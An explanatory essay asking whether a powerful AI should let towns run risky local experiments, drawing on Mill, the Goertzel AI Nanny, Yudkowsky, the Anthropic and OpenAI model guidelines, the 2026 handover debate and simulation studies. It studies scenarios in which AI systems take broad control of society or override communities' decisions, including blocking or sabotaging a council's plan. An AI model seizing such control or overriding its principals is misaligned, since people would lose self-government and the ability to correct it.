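# Should a powerful AI tolerate some preventable harm so that societies can keep experimenting?

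## The question and the argument for tolerating some harm

An AI able to foresee and stop most accidents, bad decisions and failed social schemes would have to decide how many of them to stop. The argument for tolerating some harm is that societies find better ways of doing things largely by trying different ones, that some of these trials injure people, and that an AI which prevented every injury would also prevent much of the experimentation. The question comes from nineteenth-century arguments about liberty. It has become less remote with the 2026 dispute over handover, the deliberate transfer of control over society's main decisions from humans to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) criticises handover for leaving little room for human self-determination.

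### The town case

Suppose a hundred towns of similar size run emergency care the same way, and in each, 100 people a year are left with a serious injury after an emergency. One town wants to try a new way. An AI that has studied the plan gives it a 10% chance of cutting the town's serious injuries to 90 a year and a 90% chance of raising them to 120. If the AI could easily block the trial, should it?

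The 20 extra injuries that will probably follow are a preventable harm, meaning an injury or loss that the AI could foresee and stop with little sacrifice. The AI can foresee roughly how many people the trial is likely to injure, but not who they are, and it isn't certain that the trial will fail. If it were certain, there would be no reason to run the trial. The injuries are also a local harm, meaning one confined to a limited group or place, which the rest of society survives and can learn from. The other 99 towns carry on as before and can look at the results. "Local" describes only how far a harm spreads. A patient who loses the use of her legs in the trial has lost as much as she would have in a national disaster. If the AI lets the trial go ahead, the extra injuries become tolerated harm, meaning preventable harm that it knowingly doesn't prevent.

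The trial might also benefit the towns. Variation means the differences between practices in use at one time, from which a society can select. Emergency care in the hundred towns currently has none, and the trial would create some. The trial is also exploration, since the town would be trying an option of uncertain value partly to learn about it, instead of using the best option known. A town that cared only about next year's patients would keep the old way because, by the AI's estimate of the odds, the new way is the worse choice for them. The reason to try it anyway is that other towns could copy it if it succeeded. Whether that justifies the risk depends on how many towns would copy it and for how long. Suppose the towns' populations are growing older and the new way happens to suit older patients. Then a general switch to it would be an adaptation, a change in a society's practices that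 lets it do better in new conditions. A society can be said to have a capacity to experiment if it can try different practices, see how they turn out, and copy or drop them.

The AI has four options. It could block the trial, but then the town stays at 100 injuries and nobody finds out whether 90 was possible. It could warn the town by giving it the odds, and leave the decision there. It could let the trial run, then treat and compensate the injured, and perhaps help the town end the trial once the bad figures come in, though many serious injuries can't be fully repaired. Or it could say and do nothing, even though it knows the odds. Some of these can be combined (an AI could warn first and repair later), and all of them except blocking could mean tolerating some harm.

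### Mill's experiments of living, and where they stop

The best-known defence of letting people try things out, even if some attempts fail, is in *On Liberty*, the British philosopher John Stuart Mill's 1859 essay on the limits of society's authority over the individual. Mill argues that people are fallible and most of their beliefs are half true at best, so it is useful for different opinions to circulate. He thinks the same reasoning applies to conduct, so there should be "different experiments of living", whose worth people discover in practice.

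Much of Mill's third chapter defends this for the experimenter's own good. He argues that people exercise judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that someone who does a thing because it is the custom makes none. But he also argues that people who don't want liberty themselves might learn something from others' use of it. He concedes that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, but he still thinks it good that there should be differences, even if some are for the worse. A 10% chance of success would probably not have deterred him. His evidence for the social benefit is thin, though. He mainly contrasts Europe, which he thought had improved through the variety of its peoples and classes, with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years.

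In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that government operations tend to be alike everywhere, whereas individuals and voluntary associations produce varied experiments. He would leave purely local business to the localities and have central government collect what each place learns and pass it on to the others. An AI could collect and share these lessons very well without blocking any experiments.

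But the town goes beyond a limit that Mill himself set. He wanted free scope for varieties of character "short of injury to others". This limit reflects what philosophers now call Mill's harm principle, which says that society may compel an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people. The principle protects conduct that affects only the person acting, and conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Once there is "a definite risk of damage" to somebody else, Mill treats the case as a matter for morality or law rather than liberty. A 90% chance of 20 extra serious injuries is surely such a risk. And the people who will suffer them may not have chosen the trial. Some of them voted against it. Others are children, or drivers from out of town who crashed on the ring road and arrived unconscious. The council chose for them, and Mill denies that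 anyone should be free to do as he likes "in acting for another", though he was thinking mainly of husbands and parents.

This doesn't settle the matter against the trial, because Mill holds that harm to others can justify interference but explicitly denies that it always does. Whoever wins a competitive examination gains by other people's disappointment, and society allows this because it serves the general interest. So the town's supporters can still appeal to the general welfare. But the losers in Mill's examples only miss out on a post they had hoped for, which is much less serious than a spinal injury. Nor can the AI excuse itself by pointing out that it injures nobody, since Mill holds that people can cause evil by inaction and are answerable for it. He treats holding people answerable for inaction as the exception and wants compulsion used cautiously there, but saving a life is one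 of his examples of what a person may rightly be compelled to do. An agent that could prevent 20 serious injuries with almost no effort looks like a candidate for the exception. A defence of letting the trial go ahead therefore needs premises that Mill does not supply.

### What an experiment in living tests

The trial would test whether injuries go up or down. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) argues that such experiments have a more demanding purpose, which is to test a conception of the good, an idea of what makes a life go well. Her model case is Mill's own life, according to Schliesser (2024) in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who measured happiness by the amount of pleasure. Mill followed the regimen for years and then had an intellectual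 and emotional crisis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* dates to 1826–1830. He found no remedy in Bentham's theories, and on Anderson's reading this counts as evidence against them. A conception of the good passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to explain and resolve their own predicament.

Suppose the town's new system treats more emergencies at home, with a doctor on a screen. The town could learn from injury figures whether this is safer, but not whether people who had lived with it for some years felt cared for or abandoned. How they felt might change what the towns want from emergency care, and an AI would arguably find that harder to predict than an injury rate.

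Anderson's test is hard to apply directly to a town because it concerns one person's understanding of her own life. But applying the idea of experiments in living to groups has some support. Alongside Anderson's test, Schliesser presents a collective reading by the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, in which diverse groups discover new ways of living together over long periods. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) also counts experiments in living among the ways whole societies discover better norms, and illustrates this with the history of the abolition of slavery.

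Experiments were imposed on people who had no say in them long before anyone imagined an AI that might protect them. Even in the model case, Mill did not choose the experiment, which his father carried out on him. Much the same is true of New Lanark, the factory village that the industrialist Robert Owen described as an experiment in the 1810s. Owen housed, schooled and drilled the villagers according to principles he had picked for them. Schliesser points out that Owen published neither protocols nor data, so outsiders could admire the results but could not judge how good the evidence was.

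### How the argument differs from anti-paternalism

The argument for tolerating harm is easy to confuse with anti-paternalism, the view that nobody may override a competent adult's choice for that adult's own good. Mill holds both views. He thinks each person is the final judge of his own concerns, and that the mistakes a person makes against advice do less damage than letting others constrain him for his benefit. He gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to give way and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may stop him by force, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk, unless he is a child or not in his right mind.

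Anti-paternalism protects the man's choice for his own sake, even if nobody learns anything from his crossing, whereas the argument about the town protects a trial for the sake of what other towns may learn. The two can therefore give opposite answers. Mill imagines a critic who would suppress gambling and drunkenness because people have tried them since the beginning of the world and experience has condemned them. This objection has force against the argument from experiment, because repeating a known failure teaches little, so that argument gives an AI little reason to tolerate the repetition. Mill does reply that a bad example also displays its painful consequences. The objection has no force against anti-paternalism, which doesn't depend on anyone learning from the choice.

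The town is the opposite case. Society might learn a great deal from the trial, but anti-paternalism can't justify it, because many of the people bearing the risk did not choose to take it. If every possible patient were a competent adult who had agreed to the new system, anti-paternalism would be reason enough for the AI to warn them and then not interfere, without a further argument about what society learns.

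Even a warning can interfere with an experiment. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, notes that trying to persuade someone out of a plan is a kind of interference, though not all interference breaches toleration. Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a form of coercion. If an AI has an excellent record on emergency care, perhaps no council would dare to ignore its warnings, in which case warning a council would have much the same effect as blocking its plan.

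### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. No planner, AI included, can foresee all that a society will need.
2. Varied, self-directed behaviour supplies adaptations.
3. Preventing every preventable local harm would shrink that variation.
4. The long-run gain exceeds the harm tolerated.
5. Leaving the victims unprotected for this reason is permissible.

If all five premises hold, an AI has good reason to allow some preventable local harms and does nothing wrong by allowing them. Which harms it should allow is a separate question. Each premise could be false for a different reason.

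For the argument to work, the AI's forecasts must miss enough of what real trials would reveal for the difference to matter. This is a stronger claim than premise 1 read literally, which is almost impossible to deny because nobody foresees everything. The stronger claim would be false for emergency care if the AI could predict how the new system would turn out in each town, including what the residents would think of it after living with it. A long record of human trials, across many fields, that revealed nothing the AI had not predicted would also refute it. The premise is also in slight tension with the set-up, which assumes that the AI can predict most harms. The two don't contradict each other, because predicting that a plan will injure people may be much easier than predicting what a society will want in thirty years. But the better the AI gets at predicting injuries, the more reason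 there is to ask how much worse it is at predicting what societies will want.

Premise 2 would fail if useful changes came almost entirely from central design, or if towns did things differently and nobody ever copied the ones that did well. The word "self-directed" adds a separate claim. If the AI chose the trials, assigned them to willing towns and got as many useful results as the towns get by choosing for themselves, variation would still matter, but self-direction would add nothing to the supply of adaptations.

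Premise 3 is false if the AI can prevent the injuries without stopping the trials. The AI might let the town run its new system, step in whenever the system was about to fail a patient, and publish a count of these failures so that the other towns learned just as much. People might even experiment more if failure harmed them less. To defend the premise, one would have to show that such rescues spoil the experiment or are impossible in many trials.

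Premise 4 is a quantitative claim. It fails if successes are too rare, if they spread to only five towns instead of the expected 99, or if harms that looked local turn out to affect other places. It could also hold in one field and fail in another, since a bad school timetable does far less harm than a bad ambulance service, and people might learn as much from it.

Someone could accept the other four premises, reject premise 5, and hold that an agent must save a person from serious injury if it can do so with almost no sacrifice, whatever others would have learned from the injury. On that view, the policy treats the victims merely as means to someone else's benefit. A sound moral argument for this view would refute premise 5, however large the gain in premise 4, but no count of outcomes could. Mill's position gives some support to each side. He takes utility as the final appeal on every ethical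 question, which seems to make premise 5 follow easily from premise 4. But he also says that certain interests ought to count as rights, and that society may enforce respect for them however great the burden on those who refuse it.

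## Positions on how much a powerful AI should prevent

Writers on powerful AI disagree about whether it should stop trials like the town's, and about whether any AI should be in a position to stop them. These questions are separate, because a health minister without any AI could ban every risky trial in the country, while an AI in complete control of the country could allow them all. But people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other, so it helps to ask who would hold power under each position and how much that holder would prevent.

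### Nannies, night watchmen and gods

One of the most interventionist proposals comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* He imagines an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. It would delay the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow, and keep people from building other technologies that might do enormous damage. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, and it would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel thinks the idea deserves serious discussion, though he isn't certain it is a good one.

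The Nanny would ignore the town if it guarded only against catastrophes. But Goertzel also gives it a mandate to help abolish disease and involuntary death, so it would have to take an interest in a plan that will probably injure 20 more people a year. It also has a strong inhibition against any action whose result a large majority of humanity would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. That rule probably wouldn't keep it from stopping the trial, because most of humanity wouldn't object to stopping a plan with a 90% chance of making things worse, and the town's residents, who might object, are a tiny fraction of humanity.

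The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, from October 2026, is mainly about who holds power. Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (2026) reports that Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism is the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that the best way to do so may be to put aligned AIs, whose goals fit human ones, in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and sets out five versions, from weakest to strongest, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

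Most of the names come from politics. Turkey's generals long saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments they thought had betrayed it. An AI on that model would presumably leave ordinary politics to people, including a town's ambulance service. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state, which Robert Nozick defended in the 1970s, protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else. If Alexander's watchman follows that tradition, it would let the trial run as long as the council didn't lie to anyone about the odds. Many of today's health regulators would be stricter. The watchman is still second from the top of the list, presumably because an AI would have to be extremely powerful to suppress violence everywhere. An AI could therefore hold nearly all power and still prevent only a few kinds of harm.

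Alexander seems to favour the last version, according to Teslo, who quotes his reasoning. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, the AI would still have to decide how much harm to tolerate, and would need reasons for its decision, just as a human ruler would. It might block the town's trial, or it might conclude that the towns need more trials and arrange a safer one with volunteers.

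### Yudkowsky's case for better rules and fewer rescues

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence should keep out of individual lives. He starts from stare decisis, the legal doctrine by which courts follow earlier decisions. Its usual rationale is that people need to know the legal consequences of a contract or a course of action before they commit to it. Learning this changed Yudkowsky's mind about the doctrine, which he had thought foolish because later judges know more than earlier ones and no engineer would treat the designs of past engineers as binding. On this view, the role of judges is to maintain a predictable environment in which other people can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

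Yudkowsky thinks help from a much stronger agent can spoil an environment where people steer their own lives in two ways. The help can be so effective that what happens to a person no longer depends on her choices. Or she can come to rely on it so much that she stops trying, as some children of very rich parents do. Human helpers rarely cause the first problem, because they can't foresee or control enough of anyone's life. An AI might try to avoid the second by pretending that it won't help and then helping anyway when things go badly. Yudkowsky rejects this partly because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

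Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with money. An AI forecasts that a woman will earn $999,750 by her own efforts, and gives her $250 so that she has at least $1,000,000. By one way of counting, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. For any earnings *e* below $1,000,000, the AI adds 1,000,000 − *e*, so her work doesn't change her total. If the AI instead gives her a flat million and does nothing more, she ends up with 1,000,000 + *e*, and every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Yudkowsky thinks this gift interferes less with her life, though it is 4,000 times larger than the $250.

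Someone could object that the woman with the $250 does control her future, because the AI has paid and gone, and if she now stopped working she would have only $250. Whether this is a good reply depends on how to treat a reliable prediction of one's own choice, which is the subject of Newcomb's problem in decision theory. Yudkowsky takes the objection seriously but sides with the view that her effort made no difference. Oddly, this view implies that she would also lack control if the AI had picked the flat million because it wanted her to finish with exactly $1,999,750, even though nobody in the story would have behaved any differently for that reason. She would have to care about how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. A reader who commented on the essay put this more simply, saying that she cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. This is surely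 the better description, since people can test it by looking at how the AI treats others who work more or less.

In the town case, the equivalent of the $250 would be a guarantee from the AI that no town will have more than 100 serious injuries a year, which it keeps by quietly rescuing enough patients. A council that adopts a bad system then gets the same result as one that keeps the old system, so it has less reason to choose carefully. But finding a better system is as valuable as before, because it still reduces injuries to 90. The guarantee therefore does less damage than Yudkowsky's example would suggest, and it clearly benefits the patients.

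His own position partly allows for this. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it happened or whether he or the AI did it. He wants to steer when the process matters as well as the outcome. A patient with a spinal injury is probably in the same position as someone with cancer, since she wants to walk again and has no particular wish to do it by her own strength. The council does have something to steer, but much of it is other people's futures, so an argument for letting people run their own lives only partly supports leaving it to the council. The argument better supports letting the residents decide what sort of care they want to live with.

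Yudkowsky recommends a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity makes no exceptions. If an AI made exceptions, people would often plead with it, as they pray to gods. Councils might spend their time asking it for permission or rescue instead of designing better ambulance services. Another reader, in a comment, gives a reason for the rule-maker to prefer rules. Judges who know that a decision will bind later courts have an incentive to write a good rule, and are less tempted to favour whoever is sympathetic in the case before them.

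An AI that intervenes only through rules it announces in advance could still prevent a lot of harm. It could announce that no town may run a trial that it expects to add more than five serious injuries a year. This rule would stop the town's plan, which is expected to add 17 (a 90% chance of 20 more and a 10% chance of 10 fewer). Councils could still take the rule into account when planning, which they could not do with an AI that might veto anything at any stage. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore a strong argument about how an AI should intervene, but a weaker one about how much it should.

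Simple rules may also be hard to find. One commenter points out that people want improvements in complicated things, such as injuries and fairness, and that rules about these may need an intelligence to apply them, in which case people would still live under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replies that people can predict human judges, despite their complicated reasoning, because people reason in much the same way. This is less reassuring about a superintelligence, and he accepts that beings smarter than humans would be harder to predict. He also says modern legal systems fail, because no one person can know all the regulations. He offers his proposal as a minimum that any better idea should match.

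### What the companies ask of today's assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they want their present models to behave, and both want them to show considerable restraint. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but wants many limits on Claude actively intervening against harms it has not been asked to address. Even the constitution's absolute prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions. Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but it has no general assignment to stop such attacks.

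When a request could lead to harm, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors including how likely and severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how directly Claude would be causing it. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should usually lean towards that person's autonomy. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the benefits of innovation and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity, a risk for which researchers have some evidence. If a council asked for help with the emergency-care trial, Claude would probably give the odds and suggest ways to make the trial safer. It might refuse to help with the riskiest parts, since the patients haven't consented, but it would not sabotage the plan.

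OpenAI reaches a similar position more directly. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, it tells its models to pursue only the goals in their instructions, and specifically not to act as enforcers of law or morality. It wants them to support intellectual freedom, reserves its absolute prohibitions mostly for severe harms, and rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy. A model that follows these instructions would answer the council's questions honestly and leave the decision to the council.

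Neither company was writing for an AI that could foresee and stop most accidents. Anthropic says that its constitution is for a particular period of history, and that for now it wants to avoid giving AIs power that people could not later take back. Many of the reasons for restraint are also specific to that period, since Claude often sees only part of a situation, people can deceive it, and its makers can't yet verify its values. An AI without those weaknesses would need another reason to leave the town alone, and the value of experiments might be one.

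Disagreement about values might be another reason for an AI to tolerate some preventable harm. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption, which they find behind much work on aligning AI, that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough in ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI to help people live with it. They propose that AI systems should suit their context, that communities should be able to customise them, that the norms should keep changing, and that there should be many centres of authority. They would presumably accept a hundred towns running emergency care in a hundred ways. The towns might disagree about how much privacy, speed or human company to trade for safety, and letting each town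 decide is a real alternative to one AI's judgment on those questions. It helps less with whether 20 patients should suffer spinal injuries, which everyone agrees are bad.

### The handover dispute

Public debate in late 2026 has mostly been about who holds power. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's silent consensus. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes this consensus as the view that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governments. Ball thinks people accept this because it seems inevitable, whether or not they like it. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are Ball's own.

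Ball argues that believers in the consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He says that if they had known five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is fair evidence about speed, but AI could still displace as many people over a longer period. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat human competitors, societies may have to give up many basic tenets of liberalism.

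In an essay published the same month as Ball's, Teslo describes an employee at a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't want this, but he prefers it to his greatest fear, that everyone dies. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of handoverism. These figures seem to be impressions from her first weeks in San Francisco, so they are a rough guide at best. Her main objections are political. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to one.

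*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 25 November, cites people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They say that some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, stop people from harming themselves or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. For example, they argue that people should drive much less if the figures show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

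This reasoning contradicts the argument for tolerating harm, because it treats preventable harm as a reason to give AI control. But the example of a self-driving car supports only part of it, since the car prevents crashes while still going where the passenger tells it to. Extending the example to an AI that decides whether a town may try a new ambulance system requires the further claim that better foresight about injuries entitles the AI to decide which risks a community may take.

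Amodei's remarks support both sides. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said that people will really want to hand decisions over to AI where lives and safety are at stake. But Mills also reports that he expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, including some that an AI would make better, which means tolerating some harm. Both remarks apply to the town's trial, because emergency care is a matter of life and death and a council's control of its own services looks like a case for staying in charge.

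On the day Axios published its report, Anthropic's CEO called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also said the report blurred the distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. For tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, he wrote that giving AI more agency is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives" (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

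Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses AI to write software already lets it make some decisions. The remarks that Mills quotes show that Amodei wants AI to make certain decisions and people to keep others, which is less than a surrender of free will.

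Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task is about who holds power, and it works better for a taxi than for the towns. Choosing which ambulance to send is a task, and few patients would want a human to do it if an AI does it better. Deciding whether a town may run its emergency care differently from its neighbours is governing. But suppose all hundred towns, each by a free vote, let the same AI make every life-critical decision. Every council would keep its authority, but the towns may end up running emergency care the same way. The AI would in effect be deciding how much variation to allow, although nobody had asked it to govern.

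The critics also leave open how much an AI should prevent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, says that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. But even if people kept all their power, a national government could use an obedient AI to find and ban every risky local trial, and a majority might well vote for that. Teslo's worries about consent would not apply, but the towns would have no more room to experiment than under Goertzel's Nanny.

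Mowshowitz instead complains that the critics have no workable alternative. He thinks the other approaches people suggest are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to keep humans in charge through AI monitoring and control, with aligned AIs staying ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz admires Barak's post but observes that the plan needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. The only plan he knows of that is better than handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

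He may be right, but somebody still has to decide how much to prevent. If people build a superintelligence and lose power to it peacefully, what they taught it about leaving towns alone will matter more than any law they passed. If they don't build one, governments will still have AI that can predict many local failures, and ministers will have to decide which failures to stop.

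## What a society gains from trying different things

Whoever decides which local failures to stop needs some estimate of the value of the experiments that led to them. The multi-armed bandit problem in decision theory is a good starting point. A gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates, which he doesn't know. With each pull, he wins or loses money and learns something about the machine. If he always plays the machine with the best record so far, he may never discover that another is better, because he could abandon it for good after a few unlucky pulls. If he divides his pulls equally, he will learn all the rates but waste a lot of money on bad machines. Doctors testing a new drug have much the same problem, since the trial from which they would learn the most may not give its own patients the best treatment.

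How much he should explore depends largely on how many pulls he has left. On the last pull he should play whichever machine looks best, because he will have no chance to use what he learns. Earlier, it can be worth playing a machine that looks worse.

The town can run emergency care the old way or try a new way, which has a 90% chance of causing 20 extra serious injuries a year and a 10% chance of preventing 10. A one-year trial would therefore cause 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 extra injuries in expectation. If the new way succeeds, the town can keep using it and prevent 10 injuries in every later year. Since the chance of success is 10%, the expected benefit is one injury prevented per later year. A town on its own would need more than 17 further years to make up for the expected harm of the trial, while a hundred towns that all copied a success would do so in about two months.

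### Why organisations explore too little

The organisation theorist James March argues in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that organisations tend to neglect exploration, even when they need it, in favour of exploitation, which means refining and using what they already do well. The returns from exploitation come soon and fairly reliably, whereas those from exploration are "uncertain, distant, and often negative". An organisation that learns from experience therefore gets more encouragement to exploit, becomes better at it, and has even less reason to try anything else. It can become so good at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse, because its staff are still clumsy at it. The town could likewise reject a better ambulance system if the crews spent the trial year getting used to it. March also describes the opposite failure, in which an organisation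 keeps trying new ideas and never gets good at any of them.

March illustrates the problem with a simulation. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and their organisation has an official set of beliefs, called its code. In each period, people move towards the code, while the code moves towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Nobody observes the facts directly. Eventually everyone agrees, though often on some false beliefs. Over 80 runs, the final beliefs were most accurate when the code was quickly updated to reflect the views of people who were slow to adopt it. People who adopt the code quickly give up their unusual beliefs, including the correct ones, before the code can incorporate them.

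March then lets the facts change, giving each a 2% chance of flipping in every period. The code becomes more accurate for a while, but then declines until it is no better than guessing, because once everyone agrees, there is nobody left to learn from. Replacing about a tenth of the people in each period prevents the collapse, even though the newcomers know less on average than the people they replace. This gives some support to the premise that variation supplies adaptations. But March's model assumes that the people who know more than the code can always be identified, whereas a group of towns would have to work out who knows more from results.

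### The sum for a hundred towns

Suppose all hundred towns copy a success and use it for twenty years after the trial. This would prevent an expected 0.1 × 10 × 100 × 20 = 2,000 injuries, while the trial would add an expected 17. The gain is much larger because the trial affects one town for one year, while a success would benefit a hundred towns for twenty years.

The 10% chance of success and the assumption that everyone copies are both guesses, so it helps to replace them with letters. Let *p* be the chance that the trial succeeds and *c* the chance that the towns copy a success. A success that they all copy saves 10 × 100 × 20 = 20,000 injuries, so the expected saving is 20,000*pc*. The expected cost of the trial year is 20(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is 20 − 30*p*. The trial pays, on a plain sum, when

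20,000*pc* > 20 − 30*p*.

If copying is certain, the break-even value of *p* is about 0.1%. If the chance of copying is 10%, it is about 1%. The town's trial, with its 10% chance of success, would pay even if the chance of copying were only 0.9%. (This slightly understates the case for the trial, since the town would presumably keep a success that nobody else copied.)

Running several trials makes it more likely that one will succeed. If ten towns tried ten different plans, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The trials would be expected to cause 170 extra injuries and, if every town copied a success, to prevent about 13,000. Each further trial adds less benefit than the one before, because another town may already have found a plan that works. Even so, on these figures it would be worth having 46 of the hundred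 towns try different plans at once, which would be expected to cause 782 extra injuries in a single year. Many people who would accept one trial would not accept that many injuries.

### When the sum fails

How much a society gains from trying different things depends on five conditions, some more than others: real uncertainty, independent trials, visible results, copying, and reversible failures.

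The case for a trial depends on real uncertainty about whether the plan will work. If the AI knew that the plan would fail, the trial would injure 20 people for nothing, and if it knew that the plan would succeed, or could find out by simulating it, the towns could adopt it without a trial. The estimate of the odds also has to be roughly right, which is hard when the chance of success is small. A plan needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to be worth trying, and almost any plan seems to meet that threshold. But few people can tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and at the lower odds the trial would prevent an average of 2 injuries while causing 20. The calculation is therefore a much better reason to run the town's trial than to try every strange idea that a council proposes.

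The trials must also be independent. If ten towns try the same plan, the chance of success stays at about 10% while the number of injuries rises to 170. Even different plans can share a weakness. Suppose ten different plans rely on the same video link, which has a 50% chance of being useless in an emergency, and each plan has a 20% chance of success if the link works. Each plan still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65% to 45%.

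Other towns need to see the trial town's results, or they could learn little from a failure and couldn't be sure of a success. Even accurate figures can mislead, because the number of injuries varies by chance. If injuries happen independently, a system that causes 120 a year on average has a 3–4% chance of causing 100 or fewer in its first year. Because the plan is nine times as likely to be bad as good, about a quarter of the trials that appeared to do no worse than the old way would be failures. If the other 99 towns copied one of these, they would have nearly 2,000 extra injuries in the first year. Waiting for a second year's figures would reduce the 3–4% chance to about 0.5%.

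Copying can be fairly rare, as the break-even figures show, but towns have to copy what works. If they copied their most fashionable neighbour whether or not its policy worked, they would suffer an expected 1,700 extra injuries a year. The calculation assumes that governments can tell successes from failures, but how well real governments do this is an empirical question.

Finally, the town has to be able to restore its old system, even though that wouldn't undo the injuries. If it sold its ambulances and had to live with a bad system for twenty years, the expected harm from failure would rise from 18 injuries to 360. The trial would still be worthwhile if copying were certain, but not if the chance of copying were 10%, because the expected number of injuries prevented would then be only 200. If the trial had a 1% chance of starting an epidemic that seriously injured 200,000 people, that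 risk alone would cancel the whole expected benefit of 2,000 injuries prevented. The argument can therefore apply only to local harms.

### How much contact helps

The sum leaves out a drawback of copying. Once every town has copied the first success, the towns have no variation left to help them find the next one. In simulations published in 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman gave groups of agents a hard problem with many fairly good answers. Each agent copied a contact who was doing better, if it had one, and otherwise tried a small change to its own answer. Groups in which all the agents were linked to each other did better at first, but groups with fewer links found better answers in the end.

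Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found a similar pattern among people. They had 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game in groups of six, with 72 turns each to find the best remedy for an imaginary virus. Players mixed three ingredients at a time, and some mixtures unlocked a new ingredient. The game had two separate lines of discovery, and beyond a certain point a group could progress only by combining ingredients from both.

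In 12 groups, everyone saw what all five others had made. The other 12 groups began as three pairs, and each player saw only a partner's results for the first 36 turns. After that, players occasionally visited another pair for a few turns. Seven of the divided groups reached the key ingredients on both lines, while none of the groups with full contact did. The groups with full contact were ahead early on, but they usually settled on one line and on average found their best remedy by turn 35. The other five divided groups failed, three of them because all their pairs happened to follow the same line, so keeping people apart doesn't guarantee that they will try different things.

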